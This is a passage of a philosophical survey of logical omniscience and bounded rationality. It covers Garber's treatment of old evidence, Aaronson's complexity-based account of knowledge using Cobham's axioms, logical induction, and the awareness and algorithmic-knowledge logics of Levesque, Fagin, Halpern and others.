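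Garber avoids this problem by limiting the language. His model is a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. Some Bayesians instead imagine a scientific robot whose language can express everything that science might ever need. Each calculator entry is a single unit with no internal structure, and one entry can be "T implies E". Every combination of true and false among the entries counts as a possible state of the world. "T implies E" is false in some of those states, so a reasoner can doubt it without accepting bets that lose in every state.

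Nothing so far makes "T implies E" behave like an implication. Garber therefore adds a condition, for any A and B:

Pr(A and B and "A implies B") = Pr(A and "A implies B").

This condition requires credence 0 in any state where A is true and A implies B but B is false. Someone certain of A and that A implies B must therefore be certain of B, which is very nearly what Mercier and colleagues require. Garber proves that a reasoner can satisfy the condition and still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every implication except those from a tautology to a contradiction.

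His numerical example uses the three sentences T, E and "T implies E". The reasoner is certain of E, so the four states in which E is false get credence 0. The other four states are as follows.

| T | "T implies E" | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

Her credence in T is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and her credence that T implies E is also 0.4. When she discovers that T implies E, she discards the two rows where it doesn't. T is true in 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, so her credence in T rises to 0.75. If she had discovered that T does *not* imply E, her credence in T would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Old evidence has supported a new theory, and her credences over the three sentences stayed coherent.

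But she could equally well have started with other credences. With 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36 in the four rows, she still starts with 0.4 in T and 0.4 in the implication, but the discovery leaves T at 0.4. With 0.08, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.28, the discovery lowers T to 0.2. Garber notes that the discovery supports T exactly when the reasoner thinks the implication is more likely if T is true than if T is false. He couldn't find an illuminating account of when she ought to think so. He had criticised Good's rule for leaving open whether a credence should rise or fall. His own system settles this, but only given starting credences that it hardly restricts.

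The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap in 1983. He assumed that a reasoner would not become less confident in T on learning that T either implies E or implies its negation. From this assumption and Garber's condition, he proved that discovering that T implies E must raise her credence in T.

Eells shows that the assumption fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a reasoner's credence in T is 0.6, and she thinks T is as likely to imply E as to imply its negation. She is certain of E, so she would reject T if it implied the negation. If she learns only that T implies one or the other, her credence in T must fall from 0.6 to at most 0.5. Learning that T implies E could still raise her credence in T. Someone who expected Einstein's equations to get Mercury's orbit wrong would find their success all the more striking.

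Philosophers still disagree about whether this approach can work. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that it cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that standard Bayesian theory has a straightforward answer to the problem. In 2015, Hartmann and Fitelson and, separately, Sprenger proposed more general versions that also cover theories that explain the old evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. If Howson is right, the problem of old evidence is no reason to give up logical omniscience, though the example of the digit of pi still is.

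### What the calculator's owner must know

Garber's reasoner still has to be omniscient about propositional logic. She must be certain of every tautology she can build from the calculator's entries, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. Three entries give eight possible states, which anyone can check by hand, but a hundred give about 10³⁰.

This has an odd consequence when A implies B just because of how the two are built out of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner must be certain of "if A then B", because it is a tautology, but she may doubt the separate sentence "A implies B". Garber explains this by saying that she is sure the conditional is true but unsure whether it is a *logical* truth. He mentions an extra rule that would remove the oddity but sees no particular reason to adopt it.

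Eells argues that the system is too strict in requiring certainty in tautologies of any length, and too lenient in permitting doubt about "for all x, if Fx then Fx", which the calculator stores as a single unit. Moving to a richer logic wouldn't help, because some truths that the system then required certainty in would still be harder to see than some that it left open to doubt.

Eells has another example that seems even more damaging. Suppose T and E are long formulas of propositional logic, T implies E, and the scientist has entered each as a single unit. The calculator can also form two compounds, A and B, with exactly the same structure as T and E. The scientist has to be certain of "if A then B" because she is omniscient about compounds, but she may be unsure whether T implies E, although the connection is the same. It's hard to imagine a person who would see one implication and miss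 the other.

Garber could answer that nobody uses the calculator for a hundred sentences, and that it only needs to work on the small problems it is meant for. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it is less convincing as an account of rationality, because whether a doubt is permissible then depends on how someone formulated the problem.

### A finite stock of sentences

Gaifman returned to the subject in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), which defines "local" probabilities on a finite set of sentences. These probabilities have to respect only the logical relations that the reasoner can establish within that set.

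For example, suppose a child's stock contains only "this two-digit number is divisible by 3" and "the sum of its digits is divisible by 3". She may have different credences in the two, since nothing in the stock connects them. If she adds the steps of the proof that they are equivalent, her two credences have to agree.

This is closer to a measure of work than anything in Hacking or Garber, because a longer proof generally needs a larger stock. However, the size of the stock doesn't reflect the effort of choosing what to put in it. A mathematician might take a week to check a thousand-line proof that took someone else a career to find.

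The computer scientist Paul Christiano pursued a similar aim in a 2014 report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. He relaxes the demands of logical consistency so that a bounded reasoner can meet them with a tractable algorithm, while trying to keep them strong enough for the reasoner to draw useful inferences and learn from evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues group his method with Hacking's. Both let a reasoner be more confident of A than of B until she has proved that A implies B.

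### Before there is a proof

Garrabrant and colleagues object that this kind of permission leaves open which credence the reasoner should have while she has no proof. She could have credence 0.91 that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, and 0.01 in each of the other nine values, without any reason for favouring the 7. She would still comply with Hacking's laws and with Garber's, because her credences add up to 1 and she hasn't violated any logical relation she knows about.

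MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two abilities that a good reasoner should have and that she lacks or may lack. The first is noticing logical patterns among claims before she can prove or refute the claims themselves, as in the earlier case of the program that will print a single number. The second is using frequencies. Suppose she is choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular set of data, and knows that quicksort is usually faster. She could settle the question by running both, but by then she would have sorted the data, so she needs a sensible credence based on similar cases. MIRI's researchers had found a separate method for each ability and were struggling to combine them. Combining them was one of the aims of logical induction.

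Savage's question about the effort of reasoning also remains unanswered. Good's reasoner restores coherence without effort, and Garber's checks tautologies without effort. Hacking's reasoner may leave any digit of pi uncomputed, however high the stakes and however easy the calculation. Suppose a correct bet on the 87,653rd digit pays a million dollars. A person who keeps a credence of 1/10 instead of using a laptop to find the digit still complies with all of Hacking's laws.

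## Aaronson's argument from knowing how to compute

Hacking and Garber let a reasoner miss a logical fact, but they don't consider how hard the fact was to find, and the size of Gaifman's set of sentences is only a rough guide to that difficulty. Complexity theorists measure difficulty more exactly, and Aaronson's 2011 essay, which MIT Press published in a 2013 volume on computability, applies their measure to logical omniscience. Aaronson writes about knowledge rather than credence. Following the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, he asks whether a formal account of knowledge can allow people to learn something new by reasoning alone.

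Most formal accounts treat knowledge as closed under deduction, which makes everyone logically omniscient. One way to avoid this is to treat a person's knowledge as a list of true sentences, which needn't be closed under any rule. Aaronson calls this solution vacuous, since a list doesn't explain how or why anyone knows what is on it. Hacking doesn't explain this either, because he applies his laws to whatever sentences the reasoner happens to know.

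### The factors of 1591

There is no sharp line between what a person knows at once and what she could work out with some thought, so we can't simply say that people know the simple consequences of their knowledge and not the difficult ones. There is also no sharp line between what she knows already and what she knows only if someone asks. These two distinctions don't coincide. Most people have met the fact that 91 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) but may need a moment to remember it. Almost nobody has thought about 83,190, yet most people would agree immediately that it is composite.

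Aaronson takes a more serious difficulty from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. If you ask someone whether 43 × 37 = 1591, she can probably confirm it in her head, for instance as (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. But she will probably be stuck if you ask her for the prime factors of 1591. If she tried the primes in order, she would reach 37 on her twelfth attempt. Yet Stalnaker points out that the two answers have the same content, even if we distinguish contents very finely.

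Suppose we say that a person knows whatever she can answer within ten seconds. This rule doesn't settle whether she knows the prime factors of 1591, because she may be able to confirm in that time that they are 37 and 43 but not be able to find them herself. If we allow her an hour, the same problem arises with larger numbers.

### From facts to algorithms

Aaronson concludes that knowing whether individual statements are true is only a small part of what we mean by knowledge. When we ask "Do you know Spanish?" or "Do you know the rules of bridge?", we are asking whether someone has an internal algorithm for answering a large and perhaps unlimited set of questions. He suggests adding that the algorithm should answer them in a reasonable amount of time. (Computer scientists had already defined knowledge by the procedure an agent runs, under the name of algorithmic knowledge, one of four approaches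 to omniscience that Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, examine.)

Aaronson thinks mathematicians already rely on this standard when they call a prime "known". The largest known prime in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, whose digits would fill about 30,000 pages. The phrase "the next prime after it" describes exactly one number, which certainly exists, and anyone can write a program that is sure to find it within a number of steps fixed in advance. But nobody would call that number a known prime, because then anyone could break the record just by describing a larger prime.

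Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have a fast method for turning any k into the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, meaning one that takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. We have no method that provably finds the next prime so quickly. A proof of Cramér's conjecture, which says that the gap between neighbouring n-digit primes is never more than about n², would guarantee that a program could find the next prime fast enough by testing the following numbers one by one. Aaronson notes that the next prime would then count as known by his criterion. This is slightly odd, because nobody would need to have run the program.

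### Cobham's axioms

If knowing how to compute is the basic notion, it needs its own rules. Someone who can compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently can presumably compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently. But if we keep applying rules like this, we may get a reasoner who can efficiently compute everything, which would be omniscience in a different form. Aaronson argues that this doesn't happen, using axioms that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965.

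The axioms concern functions that take a whole number and return a whole number. They don't mention machines or running times. In the version that Aaronson gives, they are roughly as follows:

1. A function that always returns the same number is efficiently computable, and so is one that returns 0 for all but finitely many inputs.
2. If f and g are efficiently computable, so is the function that returns both results as a pair, coded as one number.
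3. If f and g are efficiently computable, so is the function that applies g and then applies f to the result.
4. Some basic operations are efficiently computable: adding, multiplying, counting the binary digits (bits) of a number, taking a coded pair apart, reading a chosen bit, flipping a chosen bit, and the "smash function", which turns an n-bit number into 2 to the power n².
5. If f is efficiently computable and never returns a number with more bits than its input, then it is also efficient to repeat f a limited number of times. This rule is called bounded recursion.

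By Cobham's theorem, the functions computable in polynomial time are the smallest class that satisfies these axioms. A function can therefore be built from the axioms exactly when it has a polynomial-time program.

Bounded recursion does most of the work. It defines a new function g from f by the rules

g(x, 1) = x, and g(x, k) = f(g(x, k/2)) for larger k, rounding k/2 down.

With k = 8, this gives g(x, 8) = f(g(x, 4)) = f(f(g(x, 2))) = f(f(f(x))), so f runs three times. Each further repetition requires doubling k, so 10,000 repetitions require a k with 10,001 bits. To imitate a computer, we let x encode the contents of its memory, including enough blank space for the whole run, and let f perform one step.

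The smash function supplies large enough values of k. For a 100-bit input it returns 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has the 10,001 bits needed for 10,000 steps. Applying it again to the result allows about 100 million steps. For an n-bit input, one smash allows n² steps, two allow about n⁴ and three about n⁸, so a long enough definition can reach any polynomial number of steps.

A definition has to fix the number of smashes once and use it for every input, so smashing can't allow an exhaustive search for formulas of every length. Four smashes are enough for a formula with 100 letters, since they allow about 10³² steps and the truth table has only about 10³⁰ rows. With 1,000 letters, the same four smashes allow about 10⁴⁸ steps, but the table has about 10³⁰¹ rows. When a reader of his blog asked why the third axiom doesn't already permit unlimited repetition, Aaronson similarly answered that we may apply the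 axiom only a fixed number of times, not a number that grows with the input.

The limit on the size of f's results is also necessary. Squaring a number is easy, but it doubles the number of bits. If we started with a 100-bit number and squared it a hundred times, we would get a number with about 10³² bits, which nobody could write down. For a similar reason, the basic operations don't include raising one number to the power of another.

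So a reasoner can know how to compute everything that follows from the axioms without being omniscient. Aaronson's general explanation is that there are more functions on the whole numbers than possible definitions, so any system of definitions misses almost all of them. This seems too weak by itself, because it applies equally to the class of all computable functions, and someone who could efficiently compute all of those would be omniscient enough for most purposes. It matters more which functions Cobham's axioms miss. They provably miss perfect play at chess on an n × n board. If P ≠ NP, they also miss recognising tautologies, which a coherent reasoner with an open mind would have to do.

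Aaronson admits that the axioms seem to assume polynomial time indirectly, through the smash function and the limit on size. If the smash function had returned numbers with exponentially many bits, the axioms would have produced a larger class. In the 1990s, however, Leivant and, separately, Bellantoni and Cook characterised the same class without these devices. Leivant defined it as the functions whose programs one can prove correct in a certain restricted logic. Aaronson takes such results as further evidence that polynomial time is a natural notion rather than one peculiar to Cobham's axioms.

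### Infinite families of questions

Aaronson proposes to "fight omniscience with infinity" by defining knowledge in terms of the infinite families of questions a person can answer quickly, rather than single questions. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" belongs to the family that asks whether x × y = z, and schoolchildren learn a fast method for answering all of these. Nobody has a fast method for the family that asks for the prime factors of N, which includes "What are the prime factors of 1591?" Someone can therefore know how to answer every question in the first family without knowing how to answer those in the second, even if her knowledge of algorithms is closed under Cobham's rules.

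The same idea helps explain knowledge that people can't put into words. A four-year-old who wants a taller stack of books doesn't try reordering the ones she has, so in some sense she knows that the order of addition makes no difference. Aaronson imagines that she has an algorithm that outputs "true" for any particular statement of the form x + y = y + x, without examining the numbers. She can't yet process the statement that this holds for *all* numbers, so she lacks the explicit knowledge.

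Aaronson's explanation of the 1591 example depends on the unproved assumption that factoring is intractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that there are numbers of around 400 digits whose factors nobody knows or is likely to find with existing equipment and methods. It describes the evidence that factoring is intractable as circumstantial. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that factoring is intractable. Aaronson notes strong evidence that factoring is not among the hardest problems in NP, so it could be easy even if those are hard.

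With that caution, the approach handles remote digits of pi well. The relevant family of problems is to compute the nth digit, given n, and the known methods take time exponential in the length of n. A person may therefore know the definition of pi, and have overlooked nothing she could reasonably have worked out, yet not know its 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

### Learning a new algorithm

Aaronson considers the objection that his account still implies a kind of omniscience, since a person who knows how to compute every function in Cobham's class would seem unable to learn a new algorithm. He replies that she may have the "latent ability" to compute a function without knowing that she has it. She may not have thought of a suitable algorithm, or she may have one but not realise what it computes.

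For example, a ten-year-old who doesn't know the rule for divisibility by 3 can still add up a number's digits and tell whether the sum is divisible by 3. That procedure is a fast algorithm for deciding whether the number itself is divisible by 3, but she doesn't know that. Complexity theory can't explain her ignorance, because both tasks are easy.

Mathematicians were once in a similar position about primes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed only in 2004 that a polynomial-time method can decide whether a number is prime. The function was already in Cobham's class before they proved it. If everyone knows how to compute every function in the class, then every earlier mathematician knew how to decide primality in polynomial time, and Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena had nothing to discover.

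Aaronson accepts that a full account would need to explain how people know things about algorithms without being omniscient about them. But he counts his proposal as progress because it already explains some failures. For example, a person may be unable to factor a large number because no fast method exists, and not because she has missed one. This is a fair claim, but it covers only part of the original problem, since people also fail to see things that are easy to compute. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2012) and its longer 2014 version discuss adults who lose at tic-tac-toe, although a winning or drawing strategy is simple enough for many players to follow.

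 They think such a loss is hard to explain unless the loser isn't logically omniscient.

Artemov and Kuznets use complexity differently, as a test for formal theories of knowledge. An agent avoids omniscience only if, whenever she knows a statement according to the theory, there is a way to find a proof of it in polynomial time. Aaronson gives less weight to knowledge of individual statements, but Artemov and Kuznets keep it and check whether the theory attributes more of it to the agent than she could feasibly justify.

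### One question in many families

Aaronson also worries that he hasn't said which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of both "Is the large number N composite?", which people find very hard, and "Is the large number N, which ends in 0, composite?", which they find very easy. A person will probably know the answer if she notices the final 0, and not otherwise.

He therefore proposes that a person knows the answer to a single question Q only if she knows a fast algorithm for some more general type of question, G, and recognises that Q is of that type. For example, someone who notices that 1591 is 9 less than 1600 can write it as 40² − 3², which immediately gives the factors 40 + 3 and 40 − 3. Although she has no fast method for factoring in general, she has one for numbers that are a small square less than another square.

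The example of 432,150, however, fits poorly with a theory based on polynomial time. Both of its families have polynomial-time algorithms, since a number is composite exactly when it is greater than 1 and not prime, but people know one of the algorithms and not the other. In a footnote, Aaronson doubts that unaided humans can efficiently solve every problem in P. Aryal (2022), in *Computational complexity in the philosophy of mind*, makes the related complaint that what is hard for a person need not be what is hard for a computer.

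Another difficulty is that Aaronson's condition requires a person both to know an algorithm and to recognise that it applies. A reasoner can write and run ten short programs, each of which prints a different digit and stops. One of them instantly gives the correct answer to the question "What is the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi?" She still doesn't know the digit, because she doesn't know which program is right, and knowing that would be the same as knowing the digit. We could exclude this case by refusing to count a single question as a family, but then we would need a principle for deciding which families count.

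Aaronson mentions a third objection, that ordinary chess has a fixed board and so takes only a constant number of steps. Despite his replies to the objections, he thinks complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he has no idea whether a satisfying formal account of knowledge is possible. He claims only to have found a limiting case that we understand fairly well, in which the questions grow without bound and Cobham's axioms describe what a person knows how to do. He compares this to gravitational entropy, which is mysterious in general but better understood for black holes.

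Even this modest claim may not explain what some philosophers most want to know, which is what anyone gains by deducing a conclusion that the premises already contain. In *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014), Samson Abramsky writes that it is tempting to answer in terms of the complexity of the inference, "but this seems to beg the question". Knowing that a computation took a million steps doesn't tell us what sort of information it gave us. Aaronson could reply that he set out to explain why people can't answer certain questions, which is a different task. That seems right, but it means we would need a separate theory of what reasoning adds to knowledge.

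### From knowledge to rational belief

Aaronson's discussion of omniscience can explain why a person doesn't know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, but it has no rule for deciding whether she should give each possible digit a credence of 1/10 or give 7 a credence of 0.91. Other researchers connected the discussion to rational belief and action.

Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, applies Aaronson's suggestion to decisions. He proposes that, assuming P ≠ NP, a principle can be a requirement of rationality only if there is a polynomial-time algorithm for following it. He illustrates the problem with two $10 bets from Elga. One pays $25 if X happens and the other pays $25 if it doesn't, so buying both guarantees a $5 profit. A person with no definite opinion about X might reject each bet on its own, so she has to consider them together to see that she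 is passing up a certain profit.

This is easy with two bets, but suppose there are hundreds, and each pays only if three particular events turn out in a specified way. To find out whether at least one bet must pay, she has to decide whether a long formula is a tautology, which is NP-hard. If Lingamneni is right, rationality can't require her to always answer correctly. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people are obliged to come as close as they can to ideal rationality, through training, therapy and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni answers that some problems take minutes to state but might not be solved before the end of the universe, whatever devices we invent, so we can't even approach the ideal.

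In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues credit Aaronson with a compelling case that complexity must play a role in questions about logical uncertainty, and say that his arguments gave them some inspiration for their theory of credences. Aaronson had argued only about knowledge, so the extension to credences is their own. They changed the Dutch book argument. The traditional bookie may use any logical fact, and Hacking's bookie may use only what the reasoner knows. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any betting strategy that a machine can construct in polynomial time, so a bookie may know more logic than the reasoner does, provided that finding it didn't take too much computation.

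Aaronson limits the computing power of the person whose knowledge he is describing, while Garrabrant and colleagues limit that of the traders who bet against their reasoner. The reasoner has to be computable but needn't be fast, and they acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. They also attach less importance to the exact limit than Aaronson does. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition" of an efficient trader.

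## The logics of limited knowledge of Fagin, Halpern and others

Aaronson's account works best for infinite families of questions and is less useful for single statements. Logicians and computer scientists had been trying since the 1980s to describe which single statements a limited agent knows. They had a practical reason, since each machine in a network has to act on its own information, and the network's designer needs to work out what that information allows the machine to do.

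Fagin, Halpern and others started from Hintikka's 1962 account of knowledge. It represents an agent's information as the set of possible worlds she can't rule out, and she knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Suppose Ann knows her key is in her coat or in the drawer, and she finds the drawer empty. The key is in the coat in every world she still considers possible, so she knows it is there.

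Logical omniscience follows from the assumption that each world makes every statement true or false in accordance with the laws of logic. A tautology is true in every world, so Ann knows it. If she knows A and "if A then B", both are true in every world she considers possible, so B is too, and she knows B. We can't avoid this by adding or removing such worlds, because the argument holds for any set of them.

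Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, see nothing wrong with logical omniscience when a designer analyses a system from outside, because the designer attributes knowledge to each machine and no machine has to compute what it knows. They call knowledge attributed in this way implicit. But an agent can base her actions only on explicit knowledge, which she must be able to produce when she needs it.

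### Levesque's explicit belief

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", in which a statement may be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a statement if it is true in every situation she considers possible. "A or B" is true in a situation if A is true or B is true, and "not A" is true if A is false.

Let C be "the key is in the coat" and D be "the key is in the drawer". Ann can explicitly believe "C or D" and "not D" without explicitly believing C, because in one of her situations D may be both true and false while C is undecided. "C or D" is true there because D is true, and "not D" is true because D is also false, but C isn't true. The tautology "C or not C" isn't true there either, so she can fail to explicitly believe it.

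Levesque's logic has a fragment in which reasoning takes only polynomial time. Its formulas are lists of clauses, each of which joins letters and negated letters with "or". Someone who explicitly believes every clause on a list must explicitly believe a new clause exactly when the new clause contains every part of some clause on the list. Otherwise, there is a situation in which no part of the new clause is true but every other letter and negated letter is. Each clause on the list then has at least one true part, so the whole list is true and the new clause isn't. A computer can therefore check whether the new belief follows by comparing clauses, without a truth table.

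Halpern and colleagues describe a database that answers queries using Levesque's logic. It outputs "Yes" if a query follows in that logic and "?" otherwise. A "Yes" is always correct, because whatever follows in Levesque's logic also follows in ordinary logic. But if the database contains "C or D" and "not D", it outputs "Yes" to "C or D or E" and "?" to C. Almost anyone would infer C, so this seems a lot to give up for speed. The method also requires formulas in clause form, and rewriting an ordinary formula as a list of clauses can make it exponentially longer.

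### Awareness and the society of minds

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed three logics for agents who aren't logically omniscient. One extends Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs, so it can describe what Ann thinks Bob believes.

Another logic goes back to ordinary possible worlds but adds an awareness set, the set of sentences the agent is aware of. She implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. She explicitly believes a sentence if she implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Suppose Ann is aware of "C or D", "not D" and D, but hasn't considered C by itself.

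| Sentence | Implicit belief? | In her awareness set? | Explicit belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D | yes | yes | yes |
| not D | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no |

If we add C to her awareness set, Ann explicitly believes it without doing any reasoning, because C was already true in all her worlds. She explicitly believes a sentence that is true in all her worlds exactly when we have put it in the set.

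A natural rule is that Ann is aware of every sentence built from basic statements she has thought of. Halpern and Pucella note that economists use such rules for people who can't contemplate some possible outcome. But Ann has thought of both the coat and the drawer, so the rule would put C in her awareness set, along with every other sentence about the two places. She would then be omniscient about everything she could express in those terms. The rule doesn't help with pi either, since a person who wonders whether a digit is 7 has already thought of it. To represent her doubt, we have to leave "the digit is 7" out of her awareness set, so "aware" means something closer to "has worked out the answer".

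Fagin and Halpern's remaining logic treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The clusters may contradict one another. Ann might believe "C or D" when she thinks about where she usually leaves her key, and "not D" when she thinks about the drawer, but never put the two together. However, if each cluster is an ordinary set of possible worlds, every tautology and every truth about the digits of pi holds in all of those worlds, so the agent believes them all. The logic therefore explains why people often fail to combine their beliefs, but not why they can't finish a long calculation. The 1987 journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, also models time, so agents can acquire and forget knowledge.

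### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Halpern and colleagues make computation part of the definition of knowledge. An agent's local state is everything she has to go on at a given moment. They split it into a knowledge algorithm and local data, which are roughly what she knows how to do and what she has observed. When someone asks her whether she knows a statement, she runs the algorithm on the statement and her data. It always stops, with one of three outputs:

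- "Yes" means that she knows the statement.
- "No" means that she doesn't know it, which is different from its being false.
- "?" means that she can't compute whether she knows it.

She has explicit knowledge of the statement exactly when the output is "Yes". Strictly speaking, this describes belief, since an algorithm can make mistakes. Halpern and colleagues therefore call an algorithm sound if she implicitly knows the statement whenever it outputs "Yes" and does not implicitly know it whenever it outputs "No". They call it complete if it never outputs "?". With a sound and complete algorithm, her explicit knowledge is the same as her implicit knowledge.

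An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless. Halpern and colleagues connect soundness with rationality, because a rational agent doesn't want to act on false information, and completeness with expertise, because an expert rarely has to answer "?". For most purposes, an algorithm only has to be complete for some questions. If a program's decisions depend on three tests, its algorithm only has to give definite answers to those three, and only in the states where the program runs them.

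The definition also explains where an awareness set could come from. We can count an agent as aware of a statement when her algorithm outputs "Yes" or "No". If the algorithm is sound, it can't output "No" for a statement she implicitly knows, so it must output "Yes" if she is aware of the statement. She therefore explicitly knows a statement exactly when she implicitly knows it and is aware of it, as in Fagin and Halpern's logic.

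Halpern and colleagues illustrate the two parts of the local state with blackjack. A novice's data are the cards in her hand and on the table, and she uses a simple algorithm to decide whether to take another card. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and uses a better algorithm. The odds are against the novice but favour a good enough counter, who benefits from both the extra data and the better algorithm. Even if both players had the same data, they could differ in what they explicitly know.

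In cryptography, computation matters even more. Suppose Bob and Eve each have a copy of an encrypted message, but only Bob has the secret key. The encrypted text determines what the message says, so Eve implicitly knows its content. She doesn't know it explicitly, because without the key she would need an enormous amount of computing power to extract it. Bob knows that Eve has the encrypted text, so he worries about whether she has an algorithm that can break the code. A model that uses only possible worlds can't express this worry, because in it Eve knows the content whether or not she has such an algorithm. The line between data and algorithm is partly a matter of choice, since we could treat the key as something Bob knows or as part of his decryption algorithm.

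### Having an algorithm

Aaronson's account had trouble with the ten programs that each print a different digit. Halpern and colleagues raise the same difficulty with two programs, one that always outputs "Yes" and one that always outputs "No". One of them correctly reports whether Ann knows a given statement, but she has no algorithm for the question unless she knows which program to use. Halpern and colleagues deal with this by putting one particular algorithm in her local state at each moment, so we can't choose the right program for her afterwards.

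This works well for empirical questions. If Ann has no information about Lima and her algorithm outputs "Yes" to "it is raining in Lima", the algorithm is unsound, because it isn't raining there in some of the worlds she considers possible. It works less well for mathematics. Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7, and Ann's algorithm outputs "Yes" to that statement without any calculation and "?" to everything else. The digit is 7 in every world, so she implicitly knows it and her algorithm is sound. By the definition, she explicitly knows the digit, although she only guessed it.

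We could avoid this by requiring the algorithm to give the right digit for every position, which is close to Aaronson's approach. Or we could require her to have a good reason to trust the algorithm, but then we need to explain how a limited reasoner knows things about algorithms, and Aaronson didn't have an explanation either.

The definition sets no particular limit on computing time. Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds, and the algorithm must finish within one round, but the modeller decides how long a round lasts. Without restrictions on the algorithm, explicit knowledge has hardly any general properties. An agent can explicitly know A and "if A then B" without explicitly knowing B, even when deriving B would take only one more step.

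### What changes with probability

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness and algorithmic knowledge with two other approaches. One lists the sentences an agent knows. The other adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, so a statement may be both true and false, or neither. For any finite list of sentences, all four approaches can describe an agent who knows exactly those sentences.

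The awareness approach can match the others only if it allows an agent to consider *no* world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so her awareness set alone determines what she knows. If she must consider at least one world possible, she can't explicitly know both A and "not A". This restriction matters once we add probabilities, because an agent's probabilities for worlds must add up to 1, so she must consider at least one world possible.

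Suppose a large number is prime, but Alice can't tell whether it is. In the awareness approach, the number is prime in every world she considers possible, so the statement that it is prime has probability 1. Leaving this statement out of her awareness set means she doesn't explicitly know it, but doesn't change its probability. In the impossible-worlds approach, she can also consider a world where the number is composite, and divide her credence between the two. We can treat the digit of pi the same way, with ten worlds of probability 1/10 each. Nine of them are impossible, but she can't tell which.

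The drawback of impossible worlds is that they allow almost any credences. If an agent gives probability 0.5 to worlds where only A is true, 0.3 to worlds where only "not A" is true, and 0.2 to worlds where both are, her credences in A and "not A" are 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Halpern and Pucella prove that, in the most permissive version, a credence need only lie between 0 and 1.

They also suggest a more orderly way to choose the worlds. If Alice cares about whether k particular numbers are prime, we start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers. A simple test then removes the worlds she can see are impossible. It might exclude worlds where 3 is composite but keep those where 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is composite. She can remove more worlds as she calculates. This method closely resembles Garber's calculator and, like it, doesn't determine how probable each world should be.

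Real agents often use algorithms that toss coins, and Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend the definition to cover them. Such an algorithm may output "Yes" on one run and "?" on the next, so it seems unclear whether the agent knows the statement. Halpern and Pucella solve this by treating the sequence of coin tosses as an extra input. The sequence then determines the output, and the probability of "Yes" is the probability of getting a sequence that produces it.

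If the algorithm is sometimes wrong, a "Yes" is only evidence for the statement, and even a reliable algorithm's "Yes" need not make the statement probable. Suppose a test always outputs "Yes" for a prime and does so for a composite number with probability 1/1000. By Yuan's estimate, about 1 in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. Among 230,000 such numbers, we would expect a "Yes" for about 1,000 primes and 229 composites, so a "Yes" makes it about 81 percent likely that the number is prime. But if Alice has a particular number in mind, the initial 1 in 230 is itself a credence in a mathematical statement, which the theory helps her revise but does not supply.

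### The complaint that awareness sets are ad hoc

An awareness set can represent any failure of reasoning, because the modeller can leave out whatever the agent has missed. Wooldridge (1995), in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, reports Kurt Konolige's criticism that this logic and Levesque's are "essentially ad hoc and unmotivated". Konolige proposed giving an agent some initial beliefs and an incomplete set of inference rules, and counting whatever she can derive as a belief. Wooldridge thinks this is usually still too strong for an agent with limited resources, because even if the rules are weak, she would have to believe the result of applying them a million times.

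Sometimes a modeller has a good reason to leave out the details of an agent's method. In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice wants to estimate the chance that Eve has decrypted a message, but doesn't know what method Eve is using. Alice can consider some worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content and others where she isn't. This seems a reasonable way to describe Eve, but it doesn't explain why Eve's ignorance is excusable.

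Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, derive the awareness set from a belief base, a list of the sentences that the agent explicitly believes, instead of choosing it by hand. The agent is aware of every basic statement that appears in the list, and she implicitly believes whatever follows from it. Ann's list would contain "C or D" and "not D", so she would be aware of C and implicitly believe it, but she wouldn't explicitly believe it until she added it to the list. This makes awareness less arbitrary, but the logic doesn't represent how easily she could have worked C out.

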